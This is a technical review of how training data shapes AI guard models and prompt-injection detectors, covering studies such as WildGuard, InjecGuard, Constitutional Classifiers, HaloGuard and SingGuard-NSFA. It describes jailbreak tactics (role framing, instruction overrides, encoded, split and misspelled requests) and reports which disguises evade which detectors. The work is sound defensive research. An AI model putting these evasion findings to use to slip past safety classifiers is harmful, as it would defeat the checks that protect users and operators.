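The proposed repair adds a penalty to the training loss. Hossain and colleagues take 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, with some repeats, and find the internal directions that best separate the two groups. During fine-tuning they run these prompts through the old and the new model and penalise differences along those directions:

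total loss = task loss + λ · Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h_new − h_old)‖²

Here h is the model's internal representation of a prompt, U picks out the safety directions, and F gives more weight to directions along which the representations are large. The sum runs over several layers and is averaged over the prompts. The factor λ grows when the penalty and the Alpaca task would change the weights in opposite directions. With the repair, WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, lower than before fine-tuning. However, the published results don't include a false positive rate, and a guard model could also get a low attack success rate by flagging everything.

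### Is the instruction data itself to blame?

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* doesn't specify the correct output for the Alpaca examples. The models may have trained on the original answers, as in the earlier work on chat models whose method Hossain and colleagues followed. In that case each guard model practised answering questions and never practised giving a verdict, so it could lose its output format even if it still recognised harm. If every example instead carried the label "safe", and p(x) is the probability the model gives to "unsafe" for a text x, the loss is

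loss = −Σ ln(1 − p(x))

This is lowest when p(x) is zero for every text, so training on such data would not penalise a model for calling everything safe. Under either reading, the training contains no labelled harmful examples, which alone could explain a loss of protection.

A direct test would compare training on Alpaca alone with training on Alpaca mixed with labelled safety examples, using the same format and number of updates. Hossain and colleagues didn't test the mixture. Their closest experiment was the repair, which used 80 safety prompts in training and improved refusals in all three models.

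Other results also point to the missing safety examples. GuardSet has 5,000 Alpaca examples, more than twice as many as Hossain and colleagues used, and GuardAdvisor still classified 86% of harmful items correctly. However, GuardAdvisor started from a chat model, so it had no earlier guard training to forget. In work on chat models, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) calls adding safety examples during fine-tuning a promising way to limit the loss of safety, but reports that too many made the model reject harmless requests.

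*Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) shows the same pattern in a model that reads documents containing hidden instructions and should follow only the beneficial ones. Training on harmful instructions alone made the model safest but ruined its compliance with beneficial ones, and training on beneficial instructions alone had the opposite effect.

General instruction data may even help when the training also has a safety objective. *HyperSafe* (2026) presents a method, trained on 18 kinds of task, for restoring safety in fine-tuned chat models. Leaving out the instruction-following tasks raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.05% to 4.88%, while leaving out mathematics and code raised it only to 0.08%. The comparison isn't quite even, because there were six instruction-following tasks but only three in mathematics and code.

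The evidence is a good reason not to adapt a guard model with harmless text alone, but it doesn't justify excluding general instruction data from a mixture that also has labelled harmful examples. Another precaution is to prepare the model before fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changed the safety training of two chat models so that they kept more of their safety when later fine-tuned on Alpaca.

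### Trust the Typical: learning only from safe text

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses general instruction data without any harmful examples. Its system, T3, learns what ordinary requests look like and flags whatever deviates. The reference set has about 40,000 prompts from public instruction datasets, including Alpaca.

T3 uses three language models to turn each text into three lists of numbers, called embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together. For each embedding, it draws a ball around every reference text and every new text, just large enough to reach that text's k nearest neighbours. It then records whether the new text falls inside any reference ball, how many reference balls contain it, what share of reference texts fall inside the new text's ball, and whether any do. That gives 12 numbers per text, four for each embedding. A statistical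 model fitted to these numbers for safe text then scores how unusual a new text is.

T3 also has trouble with harmful requests worded like ordinary ones. If a share α of harmful texts lies in regions where safe text never occurs, the share of harmful texts that fall inside a reference ball approaches 1 − α as the reference set grows. Harmful requests worded like ordinary ones are in this second group, and T3 can separate them from safe requests only if they cluster differently.

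Ganguly and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful text gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). T3's better variant scored 0.99 on OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, compared with 0.92 for Google's Perspective API. The same variant scored lower than a guard model called DuoGuard on harmful prompts from BeaverTails (0.73 against 0.85) and on XSTest (0.68 against 0.84).

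T3's strong results are partly due to how the team built the tests. The harmful texts came from each benchmark, but the harmless ones usually came from held-out parts of T3's own reference corpus. T3 could therefore do well on OffensEval by telling social media posts from instructions. The test has no harmless posts, so it doesn't measure whether T3 would flag those too. For OR-Bench, which has harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse, the team trained T3 on 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts. The better T3 variant scored 0.93, the same as DuoGuard. The team reports no such training for DuoGuard.

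Ganguly and colleagues also claim that their models have a far lower false positive rate than other guard models when each catches 95% of harmful texts. They converted Llama Guard's verdicts into a few fixed scores, such as 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe". If those verdicts catch fewer than 95% of harmful texts, the only way to reach the target is to flag every text as harmful, which makes the false positive rate 100%. Llama Guard has that rate on most of the tests. Using the model's own probabilities instead lowered it to 49% on one hate-speech test.

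T3's published false positive rates may actually be the share of attacks it missed while accepting 95% of harmless prompts. In a test with 46 attacks disguised as study questions and 250 harmless prompts, its published rate is 4.35%. This equals two out of 46, but no whole number of prompts out of 250 gives that figure. The OR-Bench rates likewise fit the number of harmful prompts and not the number of harmless ones. If this interpretation is right, T3's false positive rate in these tests was about 5%, and the large reductions are in missed attacks.

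In the comparison on WildGuard's data, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled either "harmful" or "adversarial", so a harmless question inside a manipulative role-play counts as harmful. A guard model is penalised for correctly letting that question through, while T3 is rewarded for flagging its unusual form. Suppose 600 of the "harmful" prompts are really harmful and 400 are harmless role-plays. A perfect guard model that scores every harmful prompt 1 and every harmless one 0 would have an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. On the human-labelled part of the data, T3 scored 0.89 and the best competing guard model 0.78. These scores show that T3 is good at spotting unusual prompts, but not that it is better at recognising harm. The comparison also leaves out WildGuard itself.

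T3 also needs clean reference text. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, using the preferred answers as safe text and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method did little better than guessing, because the preferred answers also contained a lot of profanity. The researchers suggest using T3 as a fast first filter and leaving borderline cases to a model that can reason about intent. The filter would need little data, since T3's AUROC reached about 0.90 with 1,000 safe examples.

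## Which harmless examples prevent false alarms?

If all the harmless text in a mixture is about subjects unrelated to the harmful text, a guard model can classify most of its training examples correctly by looking for topic words. Suppose the mixture has 10,000 harmful requests, 500 of which contain the word "kill", and 10,000 ordinary requests about cooking, travel and homework, five of which contain it. Of the 505 requests with the word, 99% are harmful, so a model that treats "kill" as a sign of harm is almost never wrong in training. Once deployed, it will flag a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen Python process.

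Hard negatives make that shortcut useless. If developers add 495 harmless requests about killing processes, weeds or car engines, half of the requests with the word "kill" are harmless, and the word alone no longer predicts whether a request is harmful. The model can then lower its loss only by using the rest of the sentence, such as whether the target is a program or a person. WildGuard's developers included harmless counterparts to harmful prompts in its training data for the same reason. Ordinary requests are an inefficient substitute. If five in 10,000 are harmless uses of the word, developers would need 990,000 more requests to collect 495 such examples. This may be why tens of thousands of exam questions did so little to stop GuardAdvisor's false alarms.

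*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a prompt guard model from the start-up Astroware AI, distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. Boundary false positives are harmless messages close to a forbidden subject, such as a question about firearms law. Baseline false positives are everyday messages that resemble none of the listed risks but are flagged for something incidental, such as an angry tone or odd formatting. Hard negatives are meant to prevent boundary false positives, and ordinary requests are meant to prevent baseline ones.

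### InjecGuard: bias towards trigger words

Topic words are a particular problem for detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to make a language model drop its instructions and follow an attacker's. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) tested a leading detector from ProtectAI on a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The detector classified the question as an attack. Its attention weights, which roughly indicate the words a model relies on, were very high for "ignore" and low for everything else.

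Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this bias. They ranked words by frequency in attack data and in harmless data, and picked those that ranked much higher in the attack data. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then discarded irrelevant words, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini used these to write 339 harmless sentences, a third each with one, two and three trigger words, and people checked the results. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

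| Detector | NotInject | Ordinary harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 5.3 | 34.1 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 5.6 | 34.6 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 |
| InjecGuard | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

PromptGuard let through three of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject. It also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless text, so trigger words are only part of its problem. Li and Liu compare the NotInject scores with the 50% expected from random guessing. That comparison means little, because every item in the test is harmless and a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 comes close to 100%, with almost no false alarms, but it catches only 28% of attacks.

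Li and Liu first trained their own detector on 20 public datasets, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged showed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu added these to the data and retrained the detector from scratch. The new sentences made up about 1% of the training set.

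Attacks hidden in formats such as emails, tables and log files were rare in the public data, so they also generated 435 more examples across 17 formats. The ablation shows the effect of each addition, again as the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Training data | NotInject | Ordinary harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2 | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| Plus attack formats | 64.3 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
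| Plus harmless trigger-word sentences | 89.4 | 84.7 | 71.6 |
| Plus both | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

The 435 examples raised attack detection by almost 6 points but caused 37 more false alarms on the 339 NotInject sentences. Adding the harmless sentences more than reversed the increase in false alarms without reducing attack detection. When Li and Liu instead tried an existing method that discourages shortcuts by changing the training procedure, the NotInject score rose almost as much, but attack detection fell from 76% to 66%. Retraining from scratch also worked better than continuing to train the finished detector on the new sentences, which raised its NotInject score only from 64% to 68%. A shortcut therefore seems much easier to prevent than to remove.

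The NotInject gain probably overstates the benefit, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test and the 1,000 training sentences from the same instructions. The ordinary harmless text is a fairer check, since it comes from two benchmarks that other people built. Adding the harmless sentences to the public datasets raised accuracy on that text by 6 points, and adding them on top of the attack formats raised it by 4 points. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version of this work as *PIGuard*.

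Newer guard models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite model flagged two of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. Qwen3Guard's false alarms rose from none to four, and Llama Guard 4's from none to three. False alarms still rise with the number of trigger words, but the bias is small. However, these models mainly detect harmful content, and NotInject's trigger words are typical of injections, so a test built around words such as "poison" or "explosive" might cause more false alarms.

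### Constitutional Classifiers: a written list of harmless topics

Finding the biased words requires a trained model, but developers can also identify before training which harmless subjects a guard model is likely to confuse with harmful ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic did this for guard models that protect its chatbot, Claude, against jailbreaks. They wrote a "constitution", which lists harmful and harmless topics in plain language, and had a language model generate requests and answers for each topic. They then translated and reworded these examples to make more.

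One version covers only chemical weapons, and its harmless list has three groups of topics:

- Harmless chemistry includes fermentation, batteries and the colours of fireworks.
- Harmful topics outside chemistry include identity theft and Ponzi schemes. They count as harmless here because this guard model isn't supposed to look for them.
- Harmless topics outside chemistry include film reviews and tips on decluttering.

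The training data also has a fixed pool of harmless requests and answers that weren't generated from the harmless list. In one ablation, Sharma and colleagues kept this pool but left out everything generated from the list. Including the list data improved the detection of jailbreaks by over 40%.

Harmless training examples can help a guard model catch attacks by allowing a lower threshold for flagging content. The team chose the thresholds that gave the highest detection rate while keeping false alarms under fixed limits, such as 5% on single questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Suppose a guard model gives chemistry homework a harm score of 0.9 and a disguised request for a weapon 0.8. Any threshold high enough to let the homework through also lets the attack through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the homework's score to 0.3, the threshold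 can drop to 0.5 and the guard model catches the attack. Better hard negatives can therefore reduce false alarms or raise recall, depending on where the developers set the threshold.

In a second ablation, Sharma and colleagues removed the three groups of topics one at a time. Each removal made the guard models worse, especially the one that checks answers rather than requests. No single group was the most important for both. Some of the loss may come from having less data, because they don't mention replacing the removed examples, and they found in another experiment that larger training sets improve detection. Still, the result is evidence against relying on hard negatives alone, since topics that are hard to mistake for chemical weapons, such as film reviews and Ponzi schemes, also helped.

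### What Anthropic changed in later versions

The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the harmless list, used more training data and more kinds of rewording, and reset the thresholds. Guard models built this way to cover several kinds of weapons of mass destruction refused about 1.7% of traffic, and those covering only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to Claude's own refusal rate. The team made all the changes together, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the harmless list. A higher threshold alone would have removed many of the false alarms.

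The team also removed some harmless data. The prototype's training set included attacks invented by a language model and a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The team dropped both sets from the chemical-weapons version because preliminary experiments showed that the harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories and made the data noisier. The subject itself was probably not the problem, since the new harmless list still allows basic or vague information about chemical weapons. A hard negative helps only if its label is clearly right, because the model can't learn anything useful from the difference between two nearly identical questions with opposite labels.

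The remaining false alarms are concentrated in advanced chemistry. The guard models wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited understanding of chemistry, and found that larger guard models generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of detection. The harmless list may also contribute, since most of its chemistry is everyday or school-level. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false alarms by adding topics that an earlier version had refused too often and then retraining, much as Li and Liu did with single tokens.

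*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. The team generated the training data by the same method and mainly changed the system's design. It now judges each answer together with the request, and a check of Claude's internal representations that takes little compute selects which conversations go to a larger guard model. The 2025 figure was 0.38%, but the older design refused only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it, so most of the reduction came before the new design, although the 0.38% rests on a sample of just 5,000 conversations. The redesign did more for security, cutting the rate at which hired attackers found serious weaknesses by almost three-quarters. To reduce false alarms further, the team suggest synthetic examples aimed at the boundary between harmful and harmless,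 and training data that looks more like real traffic.

### HaloGuard: a harmless twin for every risk

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies Anthropic's approach to an open-weight model and systematically pairs harmful and harmless examples. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful one, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart that keeps the subject and vocabulary but has one of nine legitimate purposes, including law, history, journalism and medicine. The counterpart to arson is fire investigation, which shares terms such as "accelerant" and "ignition point". The software that assembles the dataset stops if a counterpart is missing.

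Of the 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a specific risk (hard negatives), and 17% are ordinary. Emphasizing hard negatives can cause a guard model to miss harmful requests. If every harmless example about arson sounds like a fire investigator, the model can learn to label any request that sounds like one as harmless. The developers therefore put the same framings, such as role-play or a claim to be doing research, around both harmful and harmless requests, so that the model can't use the framing to predict the label.

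An early version of the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm because the developers had translated only the harmful examples. It flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers corrected this by translating each harmful request together with its harmless counterpart. But when translated harmless examples reached about two-thirds of the data, the model missed more harmful requests in English, so the developers capped the number from each language.

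The smaller of the two finished HaloGuard models, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 91% on seven public tests, with a false positive rate of 4.3%. The next best open model in the comparison has an F1 of 87%. The larger HaloGuard, with four billion parameters, leads by the most on ToxicChat (84.5% against 75.6%) and WildGuard's test (96.2% against 88.9%). HaloGuard's developers used the training portions of both datasets for style and hard negatives, so some of that lead may come from familiarity. On OpenAI's moderation test, which isn't among the listed sources, the larger model still leads by 6 points. These comparisons can't show how much the twins contributed, because the finished models differ in many ways.

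In *SusFactor*, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues describe a detector trained on 25,000 hard negatives, about as many ordinary requests from WildChat, and 18,939 attacks. They call this weighting critical for controlling false positives, but their ablation removes only some of the attack data, so the claim about hard negatives remains untested. In a public jailbreak test, the detector wrongly flagged nine of 100 harmless requests and missed 12% of the attacks, while WildGuard wrongly flagged 45 and missed 1%.

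### SingGuard-NSFA: generating and filtering pairs

The SingGuard Team also generate harmful and harmless examples in pairs, but they leave the choice of counterpart to the language models. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes four stages:

1. The team gave 74 open-weight language models the definition of each of 160 risks in user requests, which makes 11,840 combinations. For each, the model wrote pairs consisting of a risky request and a harmless one with similar wording.
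2. They took up to one risky request per combination as a seed and had the models write new pairs based on it. They kept about 1,000 examples per risk, balanced across the models so that no single model's style dominated.
3. They translated every example into Chinese. Half of the English examples also went into one of 11 widely used languages, and the other half into one of 120 less common ones.
4. A larger language model labelled everything again, and the team discarded any example whose label changed.

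They followed the same steps for 25 risks in an agent's responses. After each of the first three stages, a separate model labelled the examples, and the team kept only those whose label matched the intended one. This filters out "harmless" requests that are really attacks and translations that have lost their harmful meaning. It probably also removes some of the most useful hard negatives, because a guard model needs training on harmless requests like those the labelling model mislabels as attacks.

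The team removed near-duplicates within the risky examples and within the harmless ones, but not across the two groups. Pairs of requests that differ by a few words but carry opposite labels are the most informative in the dataset, and an ordinary search for duplicates would delete one request from each pair.

### How many negatives of each kind?

SingGuard-NSFA's small classifiers learn from three kinds of negatives: hard negatives, harmful examples of other risks, and general harmless examples. These closely match the three groups that Sharma and colleagues removed in turn. The SingGuard-NSFA team used a rule to set the number of each kind.

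It allows up to three negatives per positive. Hard negatives come first, but there can be no more of them than positives. The other two kinds then share the remaining places equally. With P positives and H hard negatives, the cap for each of the other kinds is:

cap = (3P − H) / 2, rounded down

The prompt-injection classifier has 106,265 positives and 88,400 hard negatives. At three negatives per positive, that leaves room for 230,395 more negatives (3 × 106,265 − 88,400). Half of that, 115,197, is the cap for each of the two remaining groups, general examples and examples of other risks. The team filled the general group but used only 99,724 examples of other risks, which brought the total to 303,321 negatives, or 2.85 per positive.

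| Risk | Positives | Hard negatives | Other risks | General harmless | Negatives per positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreak | 106,265 | 88,400 | 99,724 | 115,197 | 2.85 |
| Malicious code and cyberattack | 147,935 | 46,562 | 162,414 | 198,621 | 2.76 |
| Stealing sensitive information | 174,701 | 65,107 | 185,475 | 229,498 | 2.75 |
| Dangerous operations and tool abuse | 78,611 | 34,256 | 89,016 | 100,788 | 2.85 |
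| Resource abuse | 13,477 | 13,477 | 13,477 | 13,477 | 3.00 |

The "other risks" column falls short even though the data has about 320,000 harmful requests that aren't prompt injections. The numbers fit a further rule that the team don't state, which is that each of the other four risks supplies up to a quarter of the cap. For prompt injection, a quarter is about 28,800 examples. Three of the risks can supply that many, but resource abuse (requests that make an agent waste computation) has only 13,477. The same calculation reproduces the counts for the next three rows. A category with few examples therefore also gives the other classifiers fewer examples from which to learn to tell their own risk apart from it.

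When hard negatives are scarce, the formula replaces them with the other two kinds. The malicious-code classifier has fewer than one hard negative for every three positives, and almost half of its negatives are general ones. These general negatives are harder than their name suggests, because they too resemble examples of some risk. The team's ablations don't vary the three-to-one limit or the shares within it, so nobody knows whether this composition is better than a simpler one.

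### SingGuard-NSFA's data ablation

To test how much each round of generation contributed, the team trained guard models on the pairs written from definitions alone (484,862 requests), on the pairs written from seeds (451,156), and on both merged (935,405). The table gives F1 in per cent for the mode that writes out its reasoning. The cross-source test uses text from five public datasets by other researchers.

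| Parameters | Own test: definitions | Own test: seeds | Own test: merged | Cross-source: definitions | Cross-source: seeds | Cross-source: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 94.55 | 93.20 | 94.88 | 87.71 | 87.64 | 88.55 |
| 2 billion | 95.63 | 94.70 | 95.99 | 89.15 | 87.89 | 89.24 |
| 4 billion | 96.36 | 95.93 | 96.56 | 90.42 | 90.80 | 90.73 |
| 9 billion | 96.70 | 96.58 | 96.95 | 90.23 | 91.37 | 91.29 |

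Merging the sets roughly doubled the data but never raised F1 by as much as 2 points. On the cross-source test, the two larger models did better with the seed-based pairs alone, but by less than a tenth of a point, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. For responses, the merged set was five times the size of the definition-based set and added at most 0.6 points. Both sets contain paired hard negatives, so the ablation measures the value of adding more pairs, not of having pairs at all.

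The team also averaged F1 over the five types of risk in the cross-source test, where the large differences between training sets come from just two examples. The nine-billion-parameter model averaged 74% with the definition-based pairs, 61% with the seed-based pairs and 71% with both. Resource abuse counts for a fifth of that average, but the test has only two examples of it. The published averages imply that the model's F1 on those two examples was 67%, 0% and 50%. Without that category, the three averages are 75%, 76% and 76%.

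The F1 scores understate the false-alarm problem in the cross-source results. The published precision and recall imply that the nine-billion-parameter model wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless requests on the team's own test and about 33% on the cross-source test. On the same cross-source requests, WildGuard wrongly flagged about 39% and Llama Guard 3 about 51%, and both caught fewer attacks. The harmless items are unusually difficult, and some may be mislabelled, because the original texts all come from collections used to test agents against attacks, and a vote of seven language models decided which ones were harmless. Even so, the eightfold rise suggests that hundreds of thousands of harmless examples from one pipeline prevent false alarms mainly on text similar to that pipeline's own.

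## What do adversarial and obfuscated examples add?

Hard negatives resemble harmful messages in subject or vocabulary. A message can also look suspicious because of its form, for instance when it asks a chatbot to play a character without rules. Content and form can vary independently:

| | Plain form | Adversarial form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless content | a request for a banana bread recipe | a request to play a pirate who obeys no rules and give a banana bread recipe |
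| Harmful content | a request for a cruel joke about a classmate's weight | a request to play a comedian who obeys no rules and tell the cruel joke |

A model that detects harmful content should give the same verdict whether or not an example is adversarial, and a model that detects attacks should give the same verdict whether or not the content is harmful. To learn either distinction, a guard model needs both harmful and harmless training examples, in both adversarial and plain forms. Developers can easily neglect harmless adversarial examples, because a search for attacks mostly turns up harmful ones.

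Adversarial training data comes in several kinds:

- Role framing gives the chatbot a character to play, or gives the user a false position of authority, so that a forbidden answer seems appropriate.
- Instruction overrides tell the chatbot to drop its earlier instructions, sometimes in text that imitates the system's own formatting.
- Split or encoded requests hide the wording, and the chatbot has to reassemble or decode it.
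- Altered spelling swaps, adds or removes characters while a reader can still understand the text.

Obfuscated examples are requests that have been split, encoded or misspelled. Developers usually combine several methods to collect adversarial and obfuscated examples. For the family of small attack detectors described in *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) started with public attack datasets. They then used scripts and a language model to produce variations, and had people write borderline cases that often cause false alarms.

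### WildGuard: disguising harmless requests too

When the Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard in 2024, open guard models did much worse on adversarial prompts, which disguise the request, than on plain ones. On WildGuard's test set, the original Llama Guard had an F1 of 70.5% on plain prompts and 32.6% on adversarial ones. WildGuard's training data combines synthetic adversarial prompts, synthetic plain prompts, 1,888 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and 9,491 prompts that people wrote for earlier safety datasets.

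To make the adversarial prompts, Rao and colleagues first searched real conversations for potentially harmful requests. They used GPT-4 to separate what each user wanted from the tactics that disguised it, and pooled the tactics. They then rewrote plain prompts, both harmful and harmless, using two to seven tactics drawn at random for each. The table shows the synthetic data, with totals calculated from the published counts.

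| Synthetic prompts | Prompt only | Prompt with answers | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 10,451 | 6,062 | 22,575 |
| Plain, harmless | 3,086 | 2,931 | 8,948 |
| Adversarial, harmful | 11,289 | 4,489 | 20,267 |
| Adversarial, harmless | 11,411 | 4,339 | 20,089 |

Each prompt in the "with answers" column appears twice, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. WildGuard predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The pairing prevents the model from labeling an answer from the prompt alone, which it could do if harmful prompts always came with refusals.

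An early version of the classifier also mislabelled certain kinds of answer, mainly ones that comply but add warnings. The team had GPT-4 write more answers of those kinds and added 3,501 examples, split equally among refusals, compliant answers and prompts without answers.

### WildGuard's ablation

Rao and colleagues removed one source at a time and retrained the model. They also trained a separate model for each of the three tasks. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. "Own" is WildGuard's test set of 1,725 prompts with answers, each labelled by three people, and "adv." is the adversarial part of that set. The public refusal test has 449 answers to XSTest prompts.

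| Test | Everything | Without synthetic adversarial | Without synthetic plain | Without real conversations | Without human-written | Separate model per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm: public | 86.1 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| Prompt harm: own, adv. | 85.5 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| Prompt harm: own, all | 88.9 | 84.4 | 89.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
| Answer harm: public | 82.4 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 81.9 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
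| Answer harm: own, adv. | 68.4 | 67.8 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 66.4 | 67.2 |
| Answer harm: own, all | 75.4 | 73.9 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 74.8 |
| Refusal: public | 92.8 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 93.0 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| Refusal: own, adv. | 88.5 | 88.3 | 85.7 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| Refusal: own, all | 88.6 | 87.6 | 84.9 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 87.3 |

Removing the adversarial data from WildGuard's training set lowered F1 on adversarial prompts by 8.4 points, the largest drop in the table. The model trained without that data still scored 77.1%, higher than every other open guard model in the comparison, so WildGuard's advantage on adversarial prompts came only partly from training on them. The ablation removed nearly half of the training set, and Rao and colleagues don't mention replacing it. It also removed the harmful and harmless adversarial prompts together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

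In the table, each source clearly improves performance on similar text, which is weaker than Rao and colleagues' conclusion that every source is essential. Without the synthetic plain prompts, the model did slightly better on the team's own prompts, and without the real conversations it did slightly better on their answers. The real conversations make up only 2% of the data, yet removing them lowered the score by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which also consists of real user prompts. ToxicChat is one of five tests in the public average for prompts, so this drop accounts for almost all of the 2.2-point fall in that average.

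Rao and colleagues also placed WildGuard in front of a chatbot and sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless adversarial prompts. The share of successful attacks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the chatbot refused one of the harmless prompts. Those prompts came from a dataset built with the same disguising method as the training data. WildGuard raised far more false alarms on the public jailbreak test used in *SusFactor*.

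### When disguise predicts harm

The training data for *AprielGuard* has far fewer harmless adversarial examples than harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 71,972 | 21,076 | 77% |
| Not adversarial | 59,224 | 175,442 | 25% |

Suppose a guard model trained on this data gives a single verdict, harmful or harmless. It can lower its loss by treating disguise as evidence of harm. If the content provides the same evidence in either form, the odds of harm are:

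odds(harmful) = odds for that form × P(content | harmful) / P(content | harmless)

Judged by form alone, the odds that a message is harmful are 3.4 (71,972 to 21,076) for adversarial text and 0.34 for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags a plain message only if its content is at least three times as likely to come from a harmful message as from a harmless one. It flags a disguised message unless the content is more than 3.4 times as likely to come from a harmless message as from a harmful one. A recipe request inside a strange role-play may therefore be flagged, especially if the disguise also makes the content harder to read. In WildGuard's synthetic adversarial data the odds are 1.01, so disguise alone has little effect on the verdict.

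AprielGuard labels harm and attacks separately, so it can flag an adversarial input without calling the content harmful. An operator can then log attacks but block only harmful content. However, attacks and harm remain correlated in the training data, because 77% of adversarial examples are labeled harmful. Lowering that share would require adding harmless adversarial examples or removing harmful ones.

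AprielGuard seems to distinguish attacks from harmful content on familiar data. Its developers' in-house test of agents has 1,773 harmless items, 746 of which are attacks, and the model wrongly labeled about 2% of the harmless items as harmful. Even if all of those errors were on attacks, the model would have mislabeled at most about 6% of the harmless attacks.

Separate labels work only if developers agree on what each label means. Datta and Rajasekar, who train separate outputs for jailbreaks and prompt injections, complain that WildGuard's test set applies the label "jailbreak" to a harmless question about translating a novel, which includes an instruction to override all previous requests. The question looks like the harmless adversarial text that Rao and colleagues created on purpose, and the label is wrong only if "jailbreak" refers to intent rather than form. SecWest's *Teaching a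 Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a 2026 conference talk, describes a finer division in which a classifier predicts harm, the user's goal and the disguise separately.

### What 24 examples can do

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, directly tests the effect of training without harmless adversarial examples. He built a synthetic dataset of 5,441 prompts, most of which contain a task, a quoted document and an inserted instruction. The label depends on the instruction's intent. Both harmful and harmless instructions appear inside and after the quoted document, so position is a weak clue to the label. He trained a small classifier once without any encoded or split attacks and once with 24 of them, which made up less than 1% of the training set.

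On a test of encoded and split attacks mixed with harmless prompts, the 24 examples raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5%. None of the harmless prompts in that test were encoded or split, so the model could have improved its score by flagging every prompt that was. Akhi also wrote 200 prompts, half of them harmless, using new encodings and new ways of splitting text. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

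| Form | Content | Without the 24 attacks | With the 24 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | attack | 23.3 | 96.0 |
| Encoded | harmless | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| Split | attack | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Split | harmless | 76.7 | 35.3 |

Average accuracy fell from 57.7% to 52.7% on encoded text and from 86.4% to 67.7% on split text. The classifier had therefore learned to flag text for being encoded or split, and became worse at telling attacks from harmless instructions written that way. ProtectAI's detector has the same bias, since it flagged 44 of the 50 harmless encoded instructions. This may not matter for a customer-service chatbot, because honest customers rarely send encoded text, but programmers routinely do. Akhi suggests adding harmless encoded and split examples, but hasn't tested this yet.

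Role framing may cause similar errors. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* tested its model on a set of Russian jailbreak conversations held out until the model was final. The model wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies, many of which stayed in the character that the attacker had assigned. On the paper's usual test of replies, the false positive rate was 4.3%. The paper suggests that the characters' unusual style may have caused the errors, which is plausible because the model saw the replies without the prompts.

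### Training on misspelled text

Developers can easily create obfuscated examples by running existing text through simple programs, a method known as text-noise augmentation. AprielGuard's data includes typing errors, character substitutions and reordered sentences. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes eight such changes, including random capitals, inserted symbols, and Russian typed as if the keyboard were set to English. As a precaution, its developers applied them to both harmful and harmless text. GuardSet similarly includes noisy harmless examples.

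The precaution only partly worked. The developers altered 450 harmless and 345 harmful requests in eight ways and compared the model's verdicts with those on the originals. The false positive rate rose from 5.3% to 13.9%, and the share of harmful requests the model missed rose from 4.1% to 12.3%. The keyboard change produced the highest false positive rate, 26.2%. Rewriting requests in an informal style, one of three changes absent from training, caused the model to miss the largest share of harmful requests, 30.7%.

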